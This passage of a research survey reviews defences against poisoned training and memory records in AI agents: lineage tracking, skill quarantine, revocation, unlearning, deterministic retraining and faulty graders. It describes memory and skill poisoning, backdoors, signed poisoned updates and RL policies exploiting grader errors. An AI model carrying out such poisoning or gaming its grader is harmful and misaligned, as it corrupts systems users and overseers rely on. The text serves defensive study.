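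The origin-bound rule does not avoid the problem either. The monitor can trace a summary to a web page only if it detects that the agent read the page. Louck acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which stored value an agent used, and one of the supporting studies relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The rule is best understood as a cautious form of lineage tracking that treats data as influenced wherever untrusted content could have entered.

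Louck also tested an adapted version of the MemoryGraft attack, for which Srivastava and He had measured only what the agent retrieved. Undefended agents took the attacker's action 41% of the time. The lineage rule and the origin-bound rule each reduced this to zero.

Neither approach would have stopped the 27 false patches if an attacker had signed them with a stolen key, because their origin would have appeared trusted. Lineage helps only after someone discovers the theft and marks the patches. The developers could then lower the patches' trust level and reapply MemLineage's rule to everything derived from them, though Ouyang and Hou's tests involve sources that were untrusted from the start.

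### Keeping an agent's own skills in quarantine

Some agents write small programs, called skills, and store them for later tasks. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why deleting a malicious skill may not end an attack. The researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. Coding agents read the planted skills as examples and wrote new ones containing the same harmful code. Depending on the model, this happened on 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 tasks, and the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as were originally planted.

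The researchers then removed the planted skills and let the agents continue for five rounds. With the Qwen3 model, 68% of tasks in the last round still produced a malicious skill, nearly twice the initial rate. The infection persisted with three of the six models and almost died out with two others.

Wu and colleagues estimate the average number of new malicious skills that each existing one produces per round as

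ρ = c · q · φ

where q is how often agents retrieve the skill, c is the probability that an agent copies it after retrieval and φ is the fraction of new skills that remain in the library. In this simple model, an infection eventually dies out if ρ is below 1. The estimates were poor, however. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ρ was 5.51, but malicious skills became rarer in each round. That model never retrieved its own malicious copies in 765 opportunities, apparently because other skills crowded them out.

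The proposed quarantine sets q to zero for everything the agent writes. A human or organisational curator signs the skills that agents may retrieve, and the agent's own skills go into separate storage. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent then has only a negligible chance of retrieving a malicious skill that an agent wrote, whatever the model. The proof has five conditions:

- The retrieval system returns only skills that have the curator's signature and appear in the curator's log.
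- The agent cannot use the signing key, add to the log or persuade the curator to sign its skills.
- The agent's skills stay in quarantine throughout the period.
- Any malicious skill already in the approved library got there by some other route, which the theorem does not try to prevent.
- Skills can reach the agent only through the retrieval system, so error messages, old prompts and summaries must not reveal quarantined code.

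An agent could copy a signed skill along with its signature, but the curator's log would still point to the original. The agent would have to forge a signature to get a different skill approved.

The quarantine stops malicious skills from spreading, but it also stops the agent from learning from its own useful skills. A curator could review and release some of them, but safety would then depend on how often the curator makes mistakes. Automated tools would be a weak substitute. One code scanner caught 85% of the agent-written malicious skills, but only 7% after the researchers changed how the code sent data. When no curator is available, Wu and colleagues recommend a short instruction telling the agent not to copy the kind of boilerplate that carried the attack. This instruction reduced the share of tasks that produced malicious skills to at most 6.7%.

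### Revoking a record and making it stay revoked

Developers also need to choose how much to suspend. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool for withdrawing training text by author, section or single line. Each line links to its source sections, and each section links to its authors. Revoking an author changes one field in that author's record, and later searches use the links to find every affected line. Changing the field back reverses the decision. The tool removes lines from a data file only after someone has revoked them, and it keeps an archive so that it can restore them.

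Record-level links avoid much unnecessary deletion. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, one author had contributed to 99. Without record-level links, a developer would have to delete the whole sample to be sure of removing that author's work, which is 101 times as many pages as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 pages, deleting the whole sample would remove only 1.3 times as many as necessary. But all the records tested had several authors, so even precise deletion removed other people's work.

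For experience records, the same levels could separate a dishonest issuer, a faulty batch and a single error. But OriginBlame records only direct links from an original source to the final dataset, so it would find the 27 false patches but could not trace them through the policy to the ten summaries. It also cannot remove what a trained model has already learned. After unlearning with one method, a model could still reconstruct 50–88% of the answers that should have been removed, so a policy stored in model weights may need retraining.

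An agent may keep using a record after it has been marked as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. In one case, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. Nine language models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action based on what the memory returned. Two systems returned both policies but ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

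Some systems never recorded the revocation, one recorded it but hid it from the application, and others showed it but still returned the revoked text. The agent received only the text of each memory, without its status or date, so it could not reliably tell which policy was current. Checking the source would not have helped, because the organisation had written both policies.

The paper's abstract claims that no system enforces revocation by default, which is too strong. One system, mem0, withheld an old policy by default when the researchers stored it with an expiry date, but it did not record the revocation when they supplied the change as ordinary text. Shen and colleagues propose a guard that checks every record as the agent reads it and withholds any it can identify as revoked or in conflict with a replacement. A quarantine needs the same check wherever records leave storage, including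 for training jobs, backups and cached prompts. If the ten suspended summaries remain in a search index, the operator can still read them.

### Missing links and quarantine that spreads too far

A lineage graph can miss a link because a program fails to record it, a person copies text by hand, or an attacker hides it. Ouyang and Hou tested two such cases. The attack succeeded when an agent wrote an entry without naming its untrusted parent, and also when the parent's weight was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.3. Stricter settings stopped both attacks. They refused sensitive actions based on entries without parents and counted every link with a positive weight. But refusing those actions also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email. The user would have had to confirm the instruction again.

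Developers can restore some missing links between records and their sources by comparing content. Xue edited 10% of the lines in a dataset, deleted 5% and added 5%. OriginBlame then restored links for 96–98% of the lines by matching hashes first and then meaning. The rest were new or heavily rewritten. This matching works well for routine edits, but an attacker who wanted to hide a source would rewrite the text heavily.

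Recording every possible link creates the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of an agent's records are bad, and each new record has five parents chosen at random from the previous generation. If one bad ancestor is enough to quarantine a record, developers would quarantine 4.9% of the first new generation, 22% of the second and 72% of the third. Most of those records may contain nothing false. An attacker could exploit this by planting an obviously bad record that agents retrieve often, so that developers must suspend much of the store when they discover it.

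One way to limit the spread is to restrict what suspect records can do instead of removing them. Ouyang and Hou compared two gates on 13 legitimate actions whose prompts contained both trusted and untrusted material. One gate refused to act whenever untrusted material was present, and it blocked all 13. The other checked where each important value came from, such as the recipient of a payment. It allowed nine actions, after replacing some of the attacker's values with trusted ones, and let none of the attacker's values through.

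Developers can also review the records with the most influence first and release a record when independent evidence supports it. In the incident example, they could quickly confirm the 50 patch outcomes using the monitoring system's logs. If the ten summaries mix the false claim with honest observations, deleting them and writing new ones from the honest records is safer than trying to edit out the false parts.

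## Retraining the policy without the bad records

Deleting a bad record keeps it out of future training but does not change a policy that has already learned from it. If the policy is a table of counts, developers can repair it by subtraction. In the incident example, patching had 47 successes in 67 attempts after the attack. Removing the 27 false successes leaves 20 in 40, the same figures as before the attack. *CRFU* (2025), a paper on removing data from trained models, credits Cao and Yang with rewriting traditional learning algorithms in terms of sums, which allows the same kind of repair.

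Removing a bad record from a neural policy is harder than subtracting it from a count, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Suppose a model has a single weight that estimates how often patching succeeds. It starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each outcome. A false success raises it to 0.75, a real failure lowers it to 0.375, and a real success raises it to 0.6875. The two real outcomes alone would have given 0.625. Subtracting the 0.25 that the false record originally added gives 0.4375, which is further from 0.625 than the uncorrected weight, because the later updates had already undone most of that increase.

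The policy may not contain enough information to determine what it should do without the bad records. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) explains that two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same records are removed. Suppose the developers kept only the operator's current choice, which is to patch, and the 27 false records. With the log above, removing those records should make the operator roll back. But if 36 of the 40 honest patches had worked, it should keep patching. The developers cannot tell which case applies without the honest records, so they need to keep those records after training.

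Defenders who have the records can train a new policy from scratch on everything except the bad ones. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* calls this the gold standard but says it is often too expensive or practically impossible.

### What a repeatable training run has to fix

Retraining is deterministic if the same records, code and settings always give the same policy, down to the last bit. To achieve this, developers have to fix or log:

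- the records, their order and their division into batches
- the code, including the versions of all the libraries it uses
- the starting weights and every setting, such as the learning rate at each step
- the random numbers that training uses, for example to shuffle records
- the order and rounding of numerical operations, including those that combine results from several processors
- the hardware, unless the software gives identical results on different machines

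Retraining with the same random seed can still give a different result. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains language models with very low-precision weights, used a seed for every experiment. Reruns of the same configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error, and such differences could decide whether some runs stalled. The reruns differed because a graphics processor splits a long sum into many parts, and rounding makes the last digits depend on the order in which it combines them. For example, in the common 64-bit number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶, but 10¹⁶ + (1 + 1) gives 10¹⁶ + 2.

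In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism on one machine from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting identical results on different kinds of hardware. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone could check a training step on an ordinary computer. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It keeps multiplication and addition separate, because some processors merge the two and round once instead of twice. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics processors already do. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how many processors share the work.

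A system that can repeat a training run exactly may still be poorly suited to repeating it without one record. OPEN-1B, for example, joins its documents into a continuous stream and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Deleting one document would shift the text in later windows, and the retrained model would differ from the original partly because of that shift.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a training log designed to support deleting records. For each microbatch, a small group of examples that the model processes together, the log stores the random seed, learning rate, training step and length. The seed depends on the microbatch's position, so if the developers leave a gap where a record used to be, the other microbatches can keep their original random numbers. Each entry takes 32 bytes, so a million microbatches need 32 megabytes, plus space for the list of record identifiers.

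### What exact repetition costs

Logging adds little overhead compared with making the arithmetic reproducible. On one machine with eight graphics processors, Donaghy and colleagues measured 42,100 tokens per second with their reproducible software and 288,000, or 6.8 times as many, with an optimised version of PyTorch, a standard training library. On six machines the gap narrowed to 5.2 times, mainly because communication slowed the PyTorch version more.

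Those figures exclude the time spent hashing the model's state after every step. Hashing reduced the speed on six machines from 217,400 to 169,400 tokens per second, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of this slowdown by hashing on the graphics processors. They had also switched to 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and after 400 billion tokens the model's training loss differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a comparison model trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

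Making training repeatable on the same hardware can cause a smaller slowdown. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of one widely used program for attention, a core operation in language models, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's new schedule speeds up the deterministic backward pass, which calculates gradients, by up to 1.28 times. These figures are for attention alone, so they do not measure the slowdown of a whole training run.

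In RL on language models, developers often use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same text. Splitting the model across a different number of processors also changes the results. The paper's replacement operations make the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities.

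*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews similar work on text generation. One team obtained identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the throughput loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible RL training.

### Repeating the learning without repeating the world

Developers also use "replay" for a process that involves no training. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes language-model agents that search for signals to predict stock returns. It defines deterministic replay as reconstructing a past trajectory from the logged tokens and states, without running the agents again, because their models would not reliably give the same answers. Developers can use such a log to give a learner the same records twice, but they cannot use it to find out what the agents would have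 done if one record had been missing.

When a policy collects its own training data, bad records also change what data it collects later, and retraining can't undo that. In the incident example, the false successes led the operator to patch 50 later faults instead of rolling them back. Retraining without the false records and the summaries based on them gives the right policy for the remaining log, but nobody can now observe how often rolling back those 50 faults would have worked.

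Throughout online RL training, a bad record changes the policy, and the changed policy visits states that a clean one might never have reached. Deterministic retraining on the logged records without the bad ones doesn't undo this effect, because the remaining records still include data from those states.

When the environment is software, developers can also rerun it. In a simulator, they can return to the last clean version of the policy and use it to collect new experience. In RLVR, they can have the clean model write new answers to the remaining prompts and then grade them. This can take much more computation than retraining on the old answers, since INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate rollouts as to train on them. For service failures and physical robots, developers have to decide which of the later records to keep, then collect new ones where the corrupted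 policy left gaps.

### Repeating only part of the training

If developers saved a checkpoint before training first used a bad record, they can restart from it. The checkpoint has to include the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data. How much this saves depends on the order of the records. If training uses records in order of arrival, and the 27 false ones arrived in the last tenth of the log, developers need to repeat only about a tenth of the run. If training shuffles the log, the first of the 27 will appear on average 1/28 of the way through, so restarting just before it saves less than 4% of the run on average.

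Bourtoule and colleagues proposed another shortcut in 2021, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"). It divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' outputs. As *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) explains, each record then influences only one shard's model, so developers can remove the record exactly by retraining only that model. SISA also saves checkpoints between slices of a shard, so the retraining may not have to start from the beginning. COPA later used the same kind of division to certify a policy's decisions.

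Sharding saves less retraining when the bad records are spread across many shards. If a hash assigned each of the 27 false records to one of 50 shards, the records would land in about 21 shards on average, and the developers would have to retrain 42% of the models. If each issuer's records stayed in one shard and the attacker had used one stolen key, the developers would have to retrain only one model. *CRFU* points out that sharded retraining also requires a lot of storage, because developers must keep all the training data and intermediate versions of every model. It adds that the method becomes less efficient as removals become more frequent.

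### Adjusting the trained weights

Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining by changing the existing weights so that the policy behaves roughly as if it had never seen the unwanted records. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for offline RL in two phases. The first phase lowers the policy's estimated action values on the unwanted trajectories and raises them on the others. Because these changes can make the policy unstable, the second phase brings its values on the remaining trajectories closer to those of the original policy. The method took about 1.5% of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

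Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could repair poisoned policies for three simulated robots. They altered the actions in some trajectories by setting them to 1.5 times their mean value, trained on the result and then unlearned the altered trajectories. These are the average returns when 5% of the trajectories were poisoned:

| Simulated robot | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data | After unlearning |
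|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,357 | 2,059 | 3,421 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,761 | 5,455 | 5,679 |
| Walker2D | 3,868 | 3,158 | 3,855 |

The repair was clearly effective for Hopper and Walker2D. Poisoning hurt performance less on Half-Cheetah, and the results there are harder to interpret. Poisoning 1% of its trajectories did more damage than poisoning 5%, and after unlearning the 1%, the policy scored 4.6% higher than the clean policy. Differences of a few per cent may therefore be due to chance, and the test could miss a small remaining effect. The test also measured only ordinary performance, so it does not show whether the method would remove a backdoor.

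In the main experiments, the method removed an average of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories, according to a separate tool, TrajAuditor. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the tool's reliability. Low estimated values can also be a misleading sign of forgetting. If honest trajectories pass through the same states as the poisoned ones, a policy retrained on the honest ones would still have learned how to act there, and forcing down the original policy's values in those states could make it worse than the retrained policy.

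Evidence from image classifiers is less encouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), studied Witches' Brew, an attack that alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct. Existing unlearning algorithms failed to remove the attack's effect even when given every poisoned image, whereas retraining without those images worked. TrajDeleter's success against crude changes to a robot's actions is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a carefully designed attack.

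### When some of the poison remains

All these methods assume that developers know which records to remove. In the incident table, removing one of the 27 false successes would restore the right choice, because the attacker added no more than necessary. A backdoor can survive the removal of many more records. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one, so an attacker who planted 500 could still succeed after developers removed half of them.

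Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, measured this problem with image classifiers. They added a small pattern to between 0.2% and 2% of the training images, which taught the classifiers to put any image with the pattern in one class. They then identified between one and all of the poisoned images for each repair method, and counted an image as healed if the repaired classifier gave it the right label despite the pattern. Full retraining healed 40.68% on average, because the retrained classifiers learned the pattern again from the poisoned images that remained.

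That average combines very different cases. Retraining works when developers have found all the poison, but if they remove only one poisoned image, it nearly repeats the original training. The 40.68% depends on the mix of cases that Schoepf and colleagues chose, so it is not the success rate a developer should expect from retraining.

Their own method, Potion, healed 93.72% without any retraining. It builds on selective synaptic dampening, which estimates how important each weight is to the known poison (I_p) and to the training data as a whole (I_d). If I_p is more than α times I_d, the method multiplies the weight by

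β = min(λ · I_d / I_p, 1)

where α and λ are settings. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that was 20 times as important to the poison as to the whole dataset would shrink to 5% of its size. Because all the poisoned images contained the same pattern, weights that responded to the known ones probably responded to the undiscovered ones too.

The earlier method healed 83.41% of the poison but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.68%. Potion reduced that loss to 1.41% with an importance measure less sensitive to extreme values. It also chooses its settings by observing how the classifier's behaviour on the known poison changes. An attacker who used two unrelated patterns might evade Potion, because weights that respond to one pattern may not respond to the other. Potion is also unproven on policies that choose a sequence of actions.

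The alternative is to find more of the poison before retraining. Li and colleagues' method, Δ-Influence, starts from a single test image that the classifier got wrong because of an attack. It calculates each training image's influence on that error, using the same kind of formula that CUPID applies to robot demonstrations. It then gives the test image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and recalculates the influences. These changes break the connection between the test image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned training images drops sharply. The influence of clean images doesn't change in any consistent way. Δ-Influence repeats this with many alterations and flags a training image if its influence drops by more than a set amount in nearly all of them.

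Li and colleagues tested three attacks on sets of 50,000 training images, of which 125 to 500 were poisoned. They report that their method led to the best removal in every setting. Weight-editing methods greatly reduced accuracy when the flagged images included many clean ones, but retraining tolerated such mistakes well, presumably because plenty of other clean images remained. Retraining would be less tolerant of mistakes involving rare incidents, since a few wrongly flagged records might be all the evidence there is.

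The method needs at least one example of the harm. For a policy, that could be a situation in which it took a planted action. If nobody has seen the trigger, there is nothing to trace. Li and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, so the method would need further work before it could be applied to long trajectories, where an early action may cause a much later failure.

### Making changes that developers can withdraw

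Developers can make removal easier by keeping each source's contribution in a separate part of the policy. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) does this for organisations that share a public rule but have private evidence that it is wrong in some cases. A small neural network encodes the public rule and has unused units reserved for each organisation. An organisation submits a correction, such as a lower voltage limit for a particular component, in a fixed format. A neutral body then calculates the corresponding weights and places them in that organisation's units.

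To withdraw the correction, the body restores those units to their original values. Subtracting the change instead can leave a small rounding error. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 - 0.2 gives 0.10000000000000003. O'Hare proves that if no two corrections use the same weights, restoring the original values gives exactly the network that would have existed without the withdrawn correction, whatever order the corrections arrived in. Withdrawal was exact in every draw of both main experiments. It also worked when the shared part of the network had learned from data instead of following a written rule.

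The guarantee covers only the reserved units. If a false record influenced the shared part during training, withdrawing an organisation's correction does not remove that influence. O'Hare also concedes that when the shared part is just a written rule, a table of exceptions would produce the same decisions. In the incident example, one exception might make the operator patch login failures. Developers could delete it instantly, but the operator would still have patched any login failures that occurred while it was in force, and the records of those attempts would still be in the log.

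### Checking what went into the new policy

Developers need to confirm that the retrained policy does not contain the old material, but testing its behaviour may not reveal whether it does. Salas (2026), in *Change-Provenant Supervision*, studied four adapters for a 14-billion-parameter language model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. One adapter learned from 80 approved answers, 32 of which became invalid when an organisation's policy changed. Another learned from a fully updated set. Salas tested both on 80 inputs that did not mention which of the organisation's policies applied, and the two adapters produced identical plans for all 80.

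Salas therefore checked the training files instead. A program confirmed that each adapter matched its files, extracted the answers used in training and checked whether each answer was still valid. It rejected the outdated adapter and one whose developers had added new answers without removing the old ones. It accepted the fully updated adapter and one with only the 32 invalid answers replaced. Because the list of valid answers was fixed in advance, these decisions were certain as long as the program read the files correctly. The result does not show that the accepted adapters were more accurate.

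A separate simulation tested what happens when the lineage graph is incomplete. Its six policy changes invalidated 40 answers. A complete graph flagged all 40, along with 16 that were still valid. After Salas removed one important link for each change, the graph flagged only 34 of the 40. All six resulting training sets still passed the integrity checks, because their files were intact and consistent. Checking every remaining answer directly against the new policy caught the six that the graph had missed. Developers should therefore recheck everything they intend to keep, even if the graph shows no connection to the bad records.

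Salas built new adapters rather than trying to remove anything from old ones. This is practical for many language-model policies, because developers can discard an adapter and train another without retraining the main model. It works only if the main model was never trained on the bad records.

### Comparing training with and without a record

Deterministic training lets developers isolate the effect of removing a record. In ordinary training, policies trained with and without a suspect record may differ because of the record or because of rounding. With determinism, if developers fix everything else, including the batches and random numbers of the remaining records, any difference must come from the removal.

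For a neural policy, one pair of training runs, with and without the record, is not enough to measure the record's typical effect. Training can amplify a tiny change, so removing the record might alter an action with one random seed but not with another. Developers should repeat the pair of runs with several seeds and compare the policies' actions as well as their weights. This quickly takes a lot of compute, so influence estimates are useful for choosing a few records or issuers to test.

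Exact repetition also lets an outsider check a developer's claim to have removed records. Gong and colleagues warn that a model's owner might report an unlearning request as complete without carrying it out. If training is deterministic, the remaining records can produce only one correct model, so an auditor can repeat the run and compare the two models' hashes. Approximate unlearning passes this test only if it reproduces the retrained model exactly. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) proves a formal version of this result.

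Few auditors could afford to repeat a long training run. OPEN-1B therefore publishes its full dataset, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so that many people can each check a small part. Donaghy and colleagues say this makes it possible to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. The audit would not expose poison in the published dataset, because a model trained on that data would pass. Auditors would also have to trust the team's proprietary software for reproducible arithmetic or find an independent way to check it.

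Retraining repeats any mistakes left in the records. If the ten issuers' records are out of date, the developers can remove every false success and rebuild the table on different machines, and they will still get 0.50 for patching each time, even if patching now works nine times out of ten.

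## When trusted sources are wrong

All ten issuers in the incident example could be honest, with their keys safe, and their records could still teach the operator the wrong action. Records from a trusted issuer can mislead a policy in four ways:

- A thief signs false records with a stolen key.
- An issuer makes an honest mistake and signs a false record.
- A faulty grader scores failures as successes, or successes as failures, and the issuers sign what it reports.
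- Every record is true, but the policy learns a false general rule from them.

Revoking a stolen key limits the damage once someone discovers the theft. It doesn't help with an honest mistake, a faulty grader or a false rule, because the issuer would sign the same records again with its new key.

### Two worlds with the same signed bytes

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves that a signature cannot establish whether a statement is true. Suppose an issuer signs the statement that a patch worked. The patch may have worked, or the issuer may have misread the monitor and signed the same words with the same key. A verifier that sees only the signed statement receives identical bytes in both cases. It must accept the statement equally often in both, so it cannot always be right in both.

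The proof applies only to a verifier with no other evidence. One that also read the service's own logs might be able to distinguish the two worlds. The proof also doesn't rule out a verifier being right most of the time. If 95% of an issuer's past records were accurate, a developer could accept all its new records and expect about one in 20 to be wrong. But the developer has to get the 95% figure by checking outcomes, because an issuer that was always wrong would pass the same signature checks.

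### A poisoned update that passed every check

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested what happens when signed content is false. They ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on an offline Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The model answered questions from a library of 950 passages, which the device received as a signed update. The device checked the signature and file hashes, and also refused updates that were old, expired, incompatible or signed with a revoked key. Together, these checks rejected nine kinds of invalid update, six of which would have been accepted if the device had checked only signatures and hashes.

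The researchers then chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five short passages that restated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added the passages to the library and signed it with the publisher's current key, as someone who had stolen the key or a dishonest employee could, and the device accepted it. The model then answered none of the questions correctly. It gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave a different wrong answer once.

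Checks on the content did hardly any better. One withheld an answer unless some passage had a similarity of at least 0.50 to the question. The best matches averaged 0.60 for ordinary answerable questions and 0.80 for the poisoned ones, because the false passages repeated the questions' wording. Another check tested whether a retrieved passage supported the model's answer, but a false passage does support the false answer drawn from it. Adding this check and a search for matching wording stopped only one of the 14 planted answers.

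The experiment doesn't show how little poison would be enough, since the false passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the prompt. They also followed a template that a human curator might have noticed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers have to check content before they sign it. The library held facts rather than records of past attempts, but an agent reads retrieved experience in much the same way.

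### Ten issuers with one grader

Suppose all ten issuers use the same automated test to decide whether a patch worked, and the test records 10 of the 20 failed patches as successes. Patching's recorded success rate rises from 20 of 40 to 30 of 40, or 0.75, so the operator patches. Every signature is valid, no event appears twice and no issuer exceeds its cap, so those checks don't catch the error.

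The caps and votes that limit a dishonest issuer fail here because the error affects every issuer. Each one reports three successes in four patches, so the average across issuers is also 0.75. When each issuer's records trained a separate policy, the vote was 10 to 0 for rolling back and could withstand four dishonest issuers. With the faulty test, the policies for the eight issuers whose rollbacks succeeded in four of six attempts would switch to patching, and patching would win 8 to 2.

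If a single issuer had its own faulty test, one that scored all its patches as successes, the average would be only

(9 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.55

and the operator would keep rolling back. That test is worse than the shared one, but it changes only two records.

The shared test is harmful partly because its errors favour one action. For example, a test that checks only whether error messages have stopped might pass many patches that just hide the messages. If the shared test also scored half of the failed rollbacks as successes, the measured success rate for rolling back would rise to 51 of 60, or 0.85, and the operator would still choose correctly.

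Statisticians have a simple formula for how much independent evidence remains when errors are correlated. If k estimates have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation c, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent estimates. With ten issuers, that is 3.6 if c is 0.2 and 1.8 if c is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand issuers would count as slightly less than two.

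Lineage may not reveal this dependence. Alpay and Alpay caution that records can be correlated even if they come from different originals. The 40 patch records describe 40 separate events, but the same test scored them all.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In RLVR, one grader usually scores everything the model writes, so its errors can affect any rollout. The damage depends mainly on whether the policy can trigger those errors. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, training stalled or collapsed when the policy could trigger false positives. When it could not trigger a systematic error, performance declined gradually or the harm stayed limited. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly delay learning, but note that they can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

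*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how reliably the policy could exploit an error. When the grader always rewarded the word "python", as in the earlier experiment, training collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. One model began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with an accurate grader.

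Models also differ in how many wrong labels (incorrect answer keys) they can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models coped with up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, so its training reward followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels, and a developer could not have spotted the problem from that curve.

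Changing the learning algorithm may not help either. Zhu and Kang trained models with five newer algorithms on data with 50% noise, and none did better than ordinary GRPO. On a difficult mathematics test, the models trained on noisy data with GRPO or the newer algorithms showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving.

### True records in a misleading selection, scope or order

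A policy can learn the wrong rule even if every grader is right. If the issuers withheld the records of 12 of the 20 failed patches, every remaining record would be true, but the table would show 20 successes in 28 attempts, or 0.714, and the operator would patch.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested such effects in agents that turn past experience into stored policies. In many of its 1,016 test cases, all the records are authentic within the simulated scenario, and only the conditions for learning change. Selection cases change which records the agent keeps from a fixed pool, but not how many. Scope cases change the context around the records, so that a rule suited to one context seems to apply elsewhere. Order cases change only the sequence in which the agent processes the same records.

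The researchers counted a wrong action only if the agent had acted correctly both without any memory and with memory formed under clean conditions. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions on which the change led to the wrong action:

| Model | Selection | Scope | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.3% | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 64.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.9% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
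| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.3% | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 56.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.4% | 46.9% | 37.1% |

The models qualified for different questions, so the table doesn't rank their safety. For comparison, attacks that replaced some of the true records with fabricated ones succeeded 19.1% to 78.5% of the time. Badly arranged true records were therefore about as harmful as false ones in these tests.

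Further tests on DeepSeek support the idea that the arrangement caused the errors. On the selection questions, it acted correctly 28.8% of the time with the misleading selection and 96.2% with the full pool of records, though the full pool also gave it more evidence. In the scope cases, it acted correctly 99.4% of the time inside the original context but only 26.7% outside it.

DeepSeek acted correctly on 42.1% of questions after learning from records in the order the researchers designed, and on 77.5% after learning from them in random orders. It had answered all of these questions correctly after learning in the clean order, so shuffling true records changed more than a fifth of its decisions even without an attacker, though some of that may have been ordinary variation between runs. Order doesn't affect a table of counts, because the totals stay the same, but it can affect a learner that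 updates as it goes. For example, the single-weight model described earlier ends at 0.375 after a success and then a failure, but at 0.625 after a failure and then a success.

Five defences did little to protect DeepSeek. The best lowered the average success rate across all the benchmark's attacks from 58.8% to 50.6%, mostly by reducing the success rate of order attacks from 56.8% to 21.4%. None brought the success rate of selection attacks below 63%. This is to be expected, since the defences look for bad records and each record is genuine. But Pan and colleagues set the selection and order of records directly, which a real attacker may be unable to do. Their agents also used similar memory procedures, so other designs may respond differently.

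### Misleading explanations of real successes

Other attacks combine plausible cases with a misleading explanation of what they show. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reflect on past cases and write themselves general rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual cases, with warnings about what could go wrong if the agent handles them differently. In one example, the cases described trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather before booking. The agent concluded that it must check the weather before any booking, and later did so for an indoor business meeting.

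With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59.1% of mathematics problems, 52.0% of medical questions and 71.9% of requests that required software tools. It worked best when the attacker supplied every case in the batch the agent reflected on, and had little effect when most cases were ordinary. But the effect could last: the success rate on tool requests was still 72% after 50 harmless queries.

Wang and colleagues describe their cases as locally correct, meaning that the solution works in the situation described. But when they removed the warnings and kept the cases and solutions, the attack's success rate was only 10.3% to 17.5%. The attack therefore depended mostly on the invented consequences in the warnings, which nobody had observed. One of the medical cases printed in the paper even gives a wrong diagnosis as its solution, which the attached warning corrects. The study is better evidence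 about misleading commentary than about true records.

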